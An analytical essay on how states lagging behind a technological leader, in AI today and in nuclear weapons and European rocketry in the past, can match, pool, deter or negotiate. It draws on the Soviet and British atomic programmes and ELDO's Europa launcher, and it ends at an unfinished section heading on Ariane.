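# How lagging powers can defend themselves against a technological leader, alone or together

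## What a decisive lead is and how a follower can answer it

The leader is the state or laboratory furthest ahead in a given technology, and a follower is any state or laboratory behind it. A follower that is a state is also called a lagging power. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability that the leader already has. Most lags are harmless, such as getting faster trains two years after a neighbour. But a few technologies affect war, or the running of whole economies, so directly that a follower has to ask what the leader could do to it before it catches up. The Soviet Union and Britain faced that question in 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and nearly every state faces it now over artificial intelligence.

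In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", as technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *counter considerations on ai arms races*), where "it" is the actor that holds them. A leader may have such an advantage and not use it, out of caution or scruple. People who want their own side to race for the lead mostly use milder terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* that superintelligence would give a "decisive military advantage". These are weaker advantages, because a state can be sure of beating any one rival and still be far from dominating all of them together. Followers have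 more room to act against such a state than against one that could dominate them all.

Past arms and space races give a rough idea of how large real leads are. Bostrom compared six technologies that the Cold War superpowers treated as strategically important, and estimated how long after the first state the second acquired each one.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
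| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

In many of these cases the second state had help from espionage or public information. Other states took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France fifteen and China nineteen. China put a person into orbit 42 years after the Soviet Union did. The table's range of a month to five years therefore applies only to the second state to reach each milestone.

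### Why a lead grows and why it shrinks

An AI, unlike a missile, can help build its successor. If the leader's model takes over part of AI research, the next model arrives sooner and does that research better, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The follower gets no such help until its own model reaches the same level. In an example of Bostrom's, an AI takes a year to go from human level to something far beyond it. After nine months it does most of the improving itself, and the rest takes three more months. A leader that starts six months early finishes three months before the follower reaches the nine-month point.

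Revenue can compound similarly. The developer with the best model sells the most and spends the proceeds on chips and researchers, which gives it a better chance of building the best model again. Investors and researchers also prefer to join a front-runner, and a rich front-runner can lobby for rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, listed both advantages among the factors that lengthen a lead in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

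The starting positions are uneven too. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the power of the linked chips that train and run AI models) in May 2025, and China at 15 percent. Segal expects the middle powers never to catch up if model development keeps demanding huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI systems also begin to improve themselves rapidly. Middle powers are states with real economic and technical weight that do not host the most advanced AI developers, which in practice rules out only the United States and China.

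Secrecy adds to both effects. A leader that stops publishing can still read what everyone else publishes. A follower that falls far enough behind may be unable to use even what leaks out, because it lacks the leader's newer methods and machines.

But copying is usually cheaper than inventing. A follower knows from the leader's success that the technology is possible, and often roughly how it works, so it can skip some of the dead ends. Spies can supply more detail. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, though it still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them. Hardware gets cheaper too. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, which is one version of Moore's law, a follower that waits eighteen months pays half the leader's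 price for the same computation.

Two of the leader's advantages, revenue and secrecy, also conflict, because customers can study and imitate what they buy. A leader that keeps its best work to itself has to rely on money from investors or the state. It can partly avoid this problem by selling a machine's answers while keeping the machine, as a search engine company does, although rivals can learn something from the answers too.

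### A constant lag in numbers

Whether a lead is growing depends on what one measures. Suppose capability doubles every four months for everyone and the follower stays exactly six months behind. Capability can be any quantity that grows this way, such as the length in hours of the longest task a model can manage. If the follower's capability starts at 1, then after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/4) and the leader's is 2^((*t*+6)/4).

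| Month | Follower | Leader | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.83 |
| 12 | 8 | 22.6 | 14.6 | 2.83 |
| 24 | 64 | 181 | 117 | 2.83 |

The lag never changes, and neither does the ratio, which is 2^(6/4). The difference grows 64-fold in two years.

The column that should worry the follower depends on the contest. If the outcome depends on relative strength, as it might when one side's AI attacks networks that the other side's AI defends, the follower is no worse off in month 24 than at the start. If it depends on the range of tasks that only the leader can do, the follower is far worse off. There may also be a threshold capability that lets its holder disarm an opponent. In that case neither column matters much, because the follower crosses the threshold six months late and the outcome depends on what the leader can do in those six months.

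The ratio also depends on the pace of growth. With a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *d* months, it is 2^(*L*/*d*). If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the ratio for a six-month lag rises from 2.83 to 8, and the follower would have to cut its lag to three months to bring it back to 2.83.

### Decisive without a sudden jump

Many sceptics hold that a lead of months could be decisive only if one project made a sudden leap. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar argument, noting that nuclear weapons were unusual because a state either had them or did not. Six months would matter that much in AI if a system could improve itself so fast that a side only slightly behind one day faced a rival with fusion power and starships the next. The essay doubts this would happen because computing power so often limits progress.

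*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a leader can gain a decisive advantage without a sudden leap in technology. Kokotajlo accepted his opponents' premise that many projects will advance continuously, in a future that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A thirty-year lead would therefore have been decisive in the industrial era, but no state managed to get one. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, he reasoned, a lead of between three years and about four months should have the same effect, and leads of that size are common.

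He added that leaks and spying would not keep pace with faster progress, because they depend on people and institutions. He also thought a leader could survive for about five years on outside money without selling its secrets. He put the chance that a single project would become able to dominate, in a future of this kind, at 30 percent or more. On his scale, a six-month lead equals thirty years at the industrial pace only if progress runs sixty times faster, which is in the upper part of the range.

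Kokotajlo thought it would be harder for followers to combine their AI efforts than to organise an embargo, because he believed AI research depends on rare, gifted people talking face to face. He also argued that a coalition strong enough to win would itself be one more project with a decisive advantage. His first argument is weaker if chips and money matter as much as conversation, since followers can pool those fairly easily.

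Christiano accepted part of the argument. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not believe it of a company. He had given a reason years before, when Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter: other people would more likely seize a dominant firm's assets by force than lose their own to it. (The participants could not agree on whether even the American atomic monopoly had been decisive.)

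Kokotajlo himself gave the most damaging reply in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader holds 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 30 ideas a year, the lag is three years. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, mostly through discoveries open to everyone, the follower gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas amount to a lag of less than four months. The lead needed for conquest also shrinks tenfold, from thirty years to three, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

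His own example was two identical cars on a motorway ramp. If one starts three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the lead stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both cars and supplies nine-tenths of the leading car's acceleration, the lead in seconds shrinks.

Much therefore depends on how much of the field's progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo thought that if the share is a tenth, keeping a three-year lead through the transition would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive lead. Nobody has a good way to test either figure. One reader asked whether the power to dominate might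 follow from the lead in ideas, regardless of the lead in calendar time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe".

### Balancing, and five answers

Scholars of international relations divide responses to a stronger rival into internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, and external balancing, in which it allies with others. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over two centuries the great powers relied heavily on internal balancing, arming themselves and imitating their rivals' military advances, and typically avoided external balancing. They hardly ever formed firm peacetime coalitions against a rival, and when they did form alliances, they generally doubted that their allies would be reliable.

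That finding is a reason to doubt that followers will join forces, but it is about great powers, which can usually arm alone. A state with a fiftieth of the leader's computing power cannot, so the finding is a weak guide to how such states will act.

A follower has five answers to choose from, and it can try more than one at a time.

- Match: build a comparable capability alone. This is internal balancing in its pure form. It leaves the follower dependent on nobody, but it gives no protection until the work succeeds.
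- Pool: combine money, staff, computing power or knowledge with other followers in one effort. States have done this for the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider, largely to share costs. Where security is at stake, each partner has to worry that another will take the joint results home to a secret project of its own, and that someone in the group will leak them to the leader.
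- Rely on the leader: buy or accept access to its technology, or its protection, and trust its goodwill. This is often the quickest answer and the cheapest. It lasts as long as the leader wishes; Segal points out that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxation or regulation.
- Deter: threaten a harm large enough that the leader does not use its lead, or does not complete it. The follower can do without comparable technology, but it needs a credible threat and some knowledge of how far the leader has got. A follower that expects to lose everything by waiting also has a reason to strike first.
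- Restrain by agreement: persuade the leader, and usually its nearest rival, to accept limits that each can check. The AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every field, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the plan that Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent so that neither feels compelled to race.

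Each of these answers must be judged on whether it would be ready in time and whether collaboration would improve it. Even a leader with a decisive capability needs time to exploit it, and the follower's weapon, threat or treaty has to be ready before then. Collaboration improves the defence if followers acting together would be ready sooner, or more reliably, than the best of them would alone, which is not guaranteed. Suppose two followers would each need twelve months to match the leader separately, but could do the work in eight months together. If they first spend five months settling who pays, who hosts the computers and who may see the results, they finish a month later than either would have done alone.

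## How the Soviet Union and Britain answered the American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for the next four years no other state had one. The Soviet Union and Britain were the lagging powers best placed to end that monopoly. The Soviet Union expected American threats and built its own bomb as fast as it could, with help from spies. Britain was an American ally, and its scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war. It lost access to American research in 1946, built its own weapons and regained access in 1958.

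| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 (49 months later) | October 1952 (87 months later) |
| Hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 (36 months later) | November 1957 (60 months later) |

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion fuel, and the largest American test of 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weaker design in August 1953 and Britain did so in May 1957, both before the dates in the second row.

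### The Soviet crash programme

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before any spy helped them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, the Stanford historian David Holloway said that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that ten kilograms of fissile uranium would be enough for a bomb. The German invasion that June stopped their work. In October a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists had concluded that a bomb was feasible within two or three years. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and a weapon that was years away was not a priority while German troops were advancing on Moscow. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. As late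 as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

The bombing of Hiroshima turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. Stalin signed the decree two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, and the following January he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospected or mined inside the Soviet Union, over 200,000 did construction work, and about 100,000 staffed the laboratories and plants. The Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The Soviet cost is hard to measure in roubles because the state set prices and prisoners from the labour camps did much of the manual work.

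In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get uranium, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep it from them. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control, and by December Groves was claiming that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. But Soviet searchers found another hundred tons hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on their first experimental reactor. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Uranium was less rare than Groves believed, and the Soviet Union found enough by putting 300,000 people to work looking for it.

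Espionage helped most with the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, told the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which would make a simple bomb go off too early. The Soviets had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered this themselves. Fuchs also described the American solution, implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied this design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

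Without the spies, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to the best estimates in *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book of the same name. Espionage therefore saved about a year and a half to a little over three years. It is hard to say how much of that came from the bomb design alone, because the slowest part of the work was making plutonium. The engineers had to shut down their first production reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway points out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came twenty months after the government's target date.

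### How the Soviet Union managed without a bomb

The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons with which to answer an American attack before August 1949, and very few for some time afterwards. It got through those years partly because the American arsenal was small. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), the official counts stayed secret until the Energy Secretary released them in 1993. The table compares the figures in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* with a higher series in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

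| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Holloway's book puts the American stockpile at 56 bombs in 1948, probably because the official count of 50 leaves out six weapons that the Americans retired that year. These numbers became public only in 1993, but Stalin knew from Fuchs at the time that the Americans had only a few bombs.

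Even those few bombs would have been difficult to use. From 1946 to mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb, according to Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. The bombers could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target.

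The Soviet army could threaten Western Europe, which the Americans wanted to protect. It had an estimated 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The Americans had the equivalent of two divisions in Germany, both on occupation duty, and the British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers together could muster about ten. According to a policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but the Western powers could not have defended Western Europe even against the actual Soviet force.

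American officers did not think the bomb would solve this problem. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Under the war plan that followed, the Western armies would lose continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back over several years. Holloway concludes from fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners in 1950 pictured much the same war.

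The American atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Until the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the threat that its army would overrun Western Europe deterred an American attack. This worked only because the Americans regarded losing Western Europe as a disaster, and few lagging powers can make a comparable threat.

Stalin was also careful. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and let his claims on the Turkish Straits lapse. When he blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and the Americans supplied it by air, he accepted defeat rather than fight. Avey attributes this restraint partly to the American bomb, but admits there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response during the Berlin crisis. But Stalin was unyielding in negotiations. He thought the Americans would use the bomb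 to extract concessions, and that giving way once would invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy of what he called "tenacity and steadfastness".

That policy denied Washington easy gains but helped to bring about NATO, the Western alliance founded in April 1949. The first Soviet atomic test, that August, did not make the Soviet Union safe either. The country did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November, or for a third until the end of December. Five months after the test, Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

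### American forecasts and the case for preventive war

American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's forecasts. In October 1946, its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they thought one doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. By July 1948, they gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr) shows that they were still giving mid-1953 three days before Truman announced the explosion that September. British intelligence's estimate of January 1951 was closer, but still more than a year late.

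Much of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts relied on geological surveys from before the war and assumed that export controls were working. Yet in early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied far more uranium than the surveys indicated, but the analysts trusted the surveys. They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American programme, although the Soviets, unlike the Americans, started out knowing that a bomb would work.

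A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerously strong. In principle, the argument for one was strongest while the American monopoly lasted, but an official who trusted the forecasts in 1948 would have thought the monopoly probably had five years left. Public debate in the United States peaked only in 1950. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument in favour: American superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink, even if the United States went on building more bombs each month than the Soviet Union. A larger total would mean little once both sides had enough bombs to decide a war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech.

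NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, considered a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and rejected it. It argued that an atomic strike would do great damage but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most or all of Eurasia. It also argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that winning that way would leave the country morally isolated. In September 1950, Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

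The military and moral reasons against preventive war are difficult to separate, since for most of the period both favoured restraint. Before 1949 the Americans had too few bombs to win quickly. By 1952 they had 841, but the Soviet Union had some too, and attacking it risked retaliation against allied cities and eventually American ones. The moral objection may have mattered more as the arsenal grew. Eisenhower's administration formally ruled out preventive war in 1954, when it had several times as many weapons as Truman had in 1950. A lagging power could not have counted on this restraint in advance, but Stalin was fairly confident of it. The Americans were demobilising and tired of war, and he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years.

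### Britain loses its partner

Britain began by sharing its research with the United States. In September 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, took a mission to Washington with some of Britain's most secret inventions, including the cavity magnetron, which made compact and powerful radar sets possible. In 1941 Britain also shared the MAUD report, which helped to persuade Roosevelt to back a serious American effort to build an atomic bomb. The report put the cost of a plant able to supply three bombs a month at about £5 million, a small fraction of what the Americans eventually spent.

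In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that their two countries coordinate their atomic work or even run it jointly. The British thought they were ahead, worried about American security, and responded coolly. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge the projects while it still had something to offer. By January 1943 the Americans were restricting what they told the British.

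Churchill restored the partnership through the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed on 19 August 1943. Each government promised not to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to pass information to third parties unless both agreed. Britain accepted that the American president would decide what commercial benefits it received after the war. It put its own project aside and sent scientists to the United States as a junior partner. The arrangement also gave Soviet intelligence a way to learn about the American work. Another interviewee of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History said that for a couple of years most of what Moscow knew about the Manhattan Project came through Britain.

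The agreement was secret, and Congress had never voted on it. Most members did not know of the promises to Britain when they passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act made it a crime to give classified atomic information to any foreign state. In January 1948 the British gave up their veto over American use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information. Talks on a fuller partnership followed in 1949 but collapsed early in 1950 after Britain arrested Fuchs.

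The Labour government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. It feared that the United States might not defend Britain, and it wanted a say in American decisions, though it did not expect to fight the Americans. Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, 69 months after the decision, while the Soviet crash programme had taken 48 months from Stalin's decree. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which should have been at least as useful as having spies there, but Britain put far less money and labour into its programme. When Churchill returned to office in late 1951, he found that his predecessors had spent nearly £100 million on it without telling Parliament.

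UK Defence Journal quotes Sir Leonard Owen, an engineer on the project, who thought the McMahon Act was "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to think for themselves. The journal also notes that the United States tested a hydrogen bomb only a month after the British test. This put Britain behind again just after it had closed a seven-year gap.

### Why the Americans resumed sharing

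On 3 July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange designs for nuclear weapons. Amendments in 1959 extended the exchange to nuclear materials, and the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 gave Britain access to American submarine missiles (Stoddart, *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision*). A popular explanation is that Britain regained access to American nuclear technology by proving that it could manage without it.

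American law supports that account. When Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, it allowed the government to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The congressional committee explained that the ally needed its own laboratories, factories and test site, and the ability to make several types of weapon, and that a few tests would not be enough. Only Britain qualified. France belonged to the same alliance and faced the same Soviet threat, but it had not yet tested a bomb and did not get the designs.

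Some later evidence supports the same view. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) discusses a British official memo from the 1980s, which said that the Americans "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, a period it associates with a halt in British testing. However, the officials were writing to defend a weapons budget, which gave them a reason to remember events that way.

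The timing fits the rival explanation better. Britain had its own atomic bomb from 1952, but over the next five years American law changed only once, with a modest amendment in 1954. Then on 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Three weeks later Eisenhower met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in Washington and promised to ask Congress to change the law.

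Eisenhower made that promise two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, on 8 November, so Washington was ready to share before Britain had shown it could build a full hydrogen bomb. CVCE's *Deterrence*, part of an archive on European integration, dates the first British hydrogen bomb to 15 May 1957. But the device tested that day yielded only about 0.3 megatons, well short of the megaton its designers wanted.

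American politics also mattered. According to an account reproduced in Lowry (2018), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that favouring Britain would complicate relations with other allies, and Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss doubted that Congress would agree to share hydrogen bomb secrets. Eisenhower went ahead anyway. He had long thought the McMahon Act a mistake, and British officials told the historian Baylis that many American scientists, politicians, and defence and intelligence officials agreed with him and worked with their British counterparts to get it repealed.

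It seems most likely that Sputnik and Eisenhower's sympathy led Washington to offer Britain weapon designs, and that Britain's own programme made it eligible. From 1952 to 1957 Britain had a bomb but no agreement, and after Sputnik France was an ally but had no access to designs, so neither explanation is enough by itself. The conclusion is uncertain because there are only two allies to compare, and because France's large Communist party and unstable governments gave Washington other reasons to refuse.

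Access to American weapons technology made Britain dependent on the United States in a new way. Britain adopted an American warhead design, gave up its own ballistic missile, and planned to buy an American one called Skybolt. When the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Macmillan had to negotiate for Polaris instead.

### The French, German and Italian plan

France, West Germany and Italy tried to pool their work on the bomb just as Britain was negotiating a return to nuclear cooperation with the United States. All three relied on American protection, and Sputnik made that protection look less certain, since the United States might hesitate to defend Europe if its own cities were in danger. The partners also had different things to offer. France had a bomb programme but was short of money. West Germany had money, but in 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its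 own soil. Italy could pay a smaller share and did not want to be left out of a Franco-German partnership.

The defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret protocol in November 1957. In public, the three governments mentioned only similar arms requirements, cooperation in research and production, and a steering committee to choose weapons, according to a statement in CVCE's *Extract from minutes of the 108th meeting of the WEU Council* (1958). Britain also belonged to the WEU (Western European Union), a defence organisation. *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau* (Chauvel, 1958) reports that the British representative asked which arms the agreement covered and whether the three had signed others. British newspapers had already complained about Britain's "pointed exclusion" from the talks, according to The Press' *France, Germany, Italy End Defence Talks*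 (1958).

In April 1958 the ministers agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 percent and Italy 10 percent. Pooling enrichment made sense because it needed a great deal of money and electricity, and each partner would otherwise have had to build its own plant.

Charles de Gaulle returned to power on 1 June 1958 and stopped the nuclear part of the plan within weeks. Because the agreement was secret, he never had to defend this decision in public, and we must infer his reasons mainly from what he did next. He confirmed that France would build its own strike force, as CVCE notes, and he kept the date for a first French test in early 1960. In September he asked the United States and Britain to run Western strategy jointly with France. A shared bomb would have weakened his claim to a place beside them,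 and it would have given West Germany a stake in the weapon thirteen years after the war. He also believed that a state must control its nuclear weapons alone.

The plan had depended on France needing its partners, but by mid-1958 France needed them less. Its first bomb would use plutonium, which it could already make, so it could finish without Pierrelatte. West Germany and Italy could not continue without French expertise, but they had an alternative. At a NATO summit in December 1957, the United States had offered to station warheads and missiles in Europe under American custody. Whether or not Washington intended it, this was in effect a side offer, a benefit from the leader that makes a coalition of followers less attractive.

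Cooperation on other arms continued. The Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) contains reports from the three countries' committees two years later, and the archive's summary still lists co-owned nuclear weapons among their subjects. De Gaulle's successors have nevertheless kept French weapons under French command. South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal* reported that when Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced closer nuclear cooperation with France, Germany's contribution was to send conventional forces to a French exercise.

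France tested its first bomb in February 1960. It paid for the Pierrelatte enrichment plant by itself, got highly enriched uranium from it only in 1967, and tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, almost sixteen years after the United States. German and Italian money might have brought the hydrogen bomb sooner, but it would not have sped up the first bomb, which de Gaulle wanted soonest.

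## How Europe pooled research on rockets and airliners

De Gaulle stopped the joint nuclear programme with West Germany and Italy in 1958, but in January 1961 he agreed to build a rocket with Britain. Over the next two decades West European governments pooled their research on large airliners and on launchers, the rockets that carry satellites into orbit. The United States dominated both industries. Europe's first joint launcher, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit. Its second, Ariane, and the Airbus airliners eventually competed with the best American products. Much the same governments and firms took part in all three projects, so the effect of organisation is easier to see than usual.

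### Europa, a rocket in national pieces

In April 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a nuclear missile on which it had already spent about £60 million, because an enemy could destroy it too easily on the ground. *The Launch of ELDO* (Krige, 1993) traces what happened next, mainly through British government papers. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Blue Streak as the first stage of a European launcher. He wanted to get some use out of the money already spent, and to make Britain look like a good partner because he hoped to join the European Economic Community. De Gaulle accepted because he wanted British rocket technology, some of it American in origin, for his nuclear missiles. West Germany accepted because it wanted to build up its almost non-existent space industry, and Italy because it saw a use for the satellite it was already planning.

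Seven governments signed the convention of the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) in spring 1962. Britain's final share of the cost was 38.79 percent, France's 23.93, West Germany's 18.92 and Italy's 9.78. Belgium and the Netherlands paid less than 3 percent each, and Australia provided its rocket range at Woomera. The large members insisted that an annual budget should need two-thirds of the votes, including those of states that together paid 85 percent of the money. This gave Britain, France and West Germany a veto each, because each paid more than 15 percent. The small members wanted to treat the estimated cost of £70 million as a ceiling, but they got only a promise to discuss any excess, and the budget later grew almost fourfold.

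Britain built the first stage of ELDO's rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy built the test satellites, Belgium the guidance stations and the Netherlands the radio links. Each government placed the contracts for its own part with its own firms, and the ELDO secretariat could do little more than check the cost estimates. CERN, the joint physics laboratory near Geneva, and ESRO, ELDO's sister organisation for scientific satellites, instead collected members' contributions in a central fund and placed the contracts themselves.

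| Date | What flew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1964 to November 1966 | First stage, without working upper stages (five flights) | Four successes |
| August and December 1967 | First and second stages | Both flights failed |
| November 1968 | All three stages | Third stage exploded |
| July 1969 | All three stages | Third-stage engine did not start |
| June 1970 | All three stages | Nose cone did not separate, so no orbit |
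| November 1971 | Europa II, an upgraded version | Exploded soon after lift-off |

For the last flight, the stages travelled separately to the launch site in French Guiana. Each came with its own national team, which had written its own computer programs to monitor its part, according to an eyewitness cited in *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994). The members had scrapped the rocket by February 1973 (ESA, *The origins of Ariane*).

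The experts disagreed among themselves, which weakens the common explanation that politicians ignored them. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped found CERN, warned in December 1961 that it would be hard to match three stages and a satellite made in four countries. But a West German panel of scientists, engineers and industrialists unanimously recommended joining, and the West German government joined a month later.

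Krige thinks the secretariat was weak for reasons that made sense at the time. Blue Streak was nearly ready to fly, so there was little point in taking its contracts away from the British, while the Germans were starting from nothing. Launchers also shared much of their technology with missiles, so each government wanted to control how much its partners learned. A stronger secretariat would probably have built a better rocket, but it is doubtful that the same governments would have joined.

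### Symphonie and the price of an American launch

France and West Germany had meanwhile developed two experimental communications satellites called Symphonie, and they needed another rocket to launch them after Europa failed. The United States agreed to launch the satellites, but the State Department forbade any commercial use of them, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. France and West Germany could therefore use American rockets only if their satellites did not compete with American ones.

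The Europeans had already committed to building their own new launcher when the Symphonie satellites were launched in December 1974 and August 1975, so the ban cannot be the whole reason for that decision. But it fitted an American policy that Europeans knew well. In September 1965 a presidential directive had told American agencies not to give other countries help that would significantly encourage their own communications satellite systems. The directive protected Intelsat, an international satellite consortium in which an American company initially held 61 percent. French officials had long argued that the United States would never launch a satellite that might take business from American firms. The British Labour government of the 1960s preferred to buy American launches because it did not believe a European rocket could cover its costs.

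In 1969 the United States also invited Europe to contribute to the programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings, including the reusable Space Shuttle, which it said would make ordinary rockets obsolete. Europe would pay up to 10 percent of the cost, or about $1 billion over ten years. ELDO was to work on a "space tug" for moving satellites between orbits, but the United States later decided on its own not to build it with Europe. Krige lists that decision among the reasons ELDO closed.

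Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, describes the new launcher as part of a wider quarrel with the United States. Economic crises, Vietnam and Watergate had weakened European confidence in American leadership, and Western Europe became more willing to try its own solutions.

### How France led Ariane

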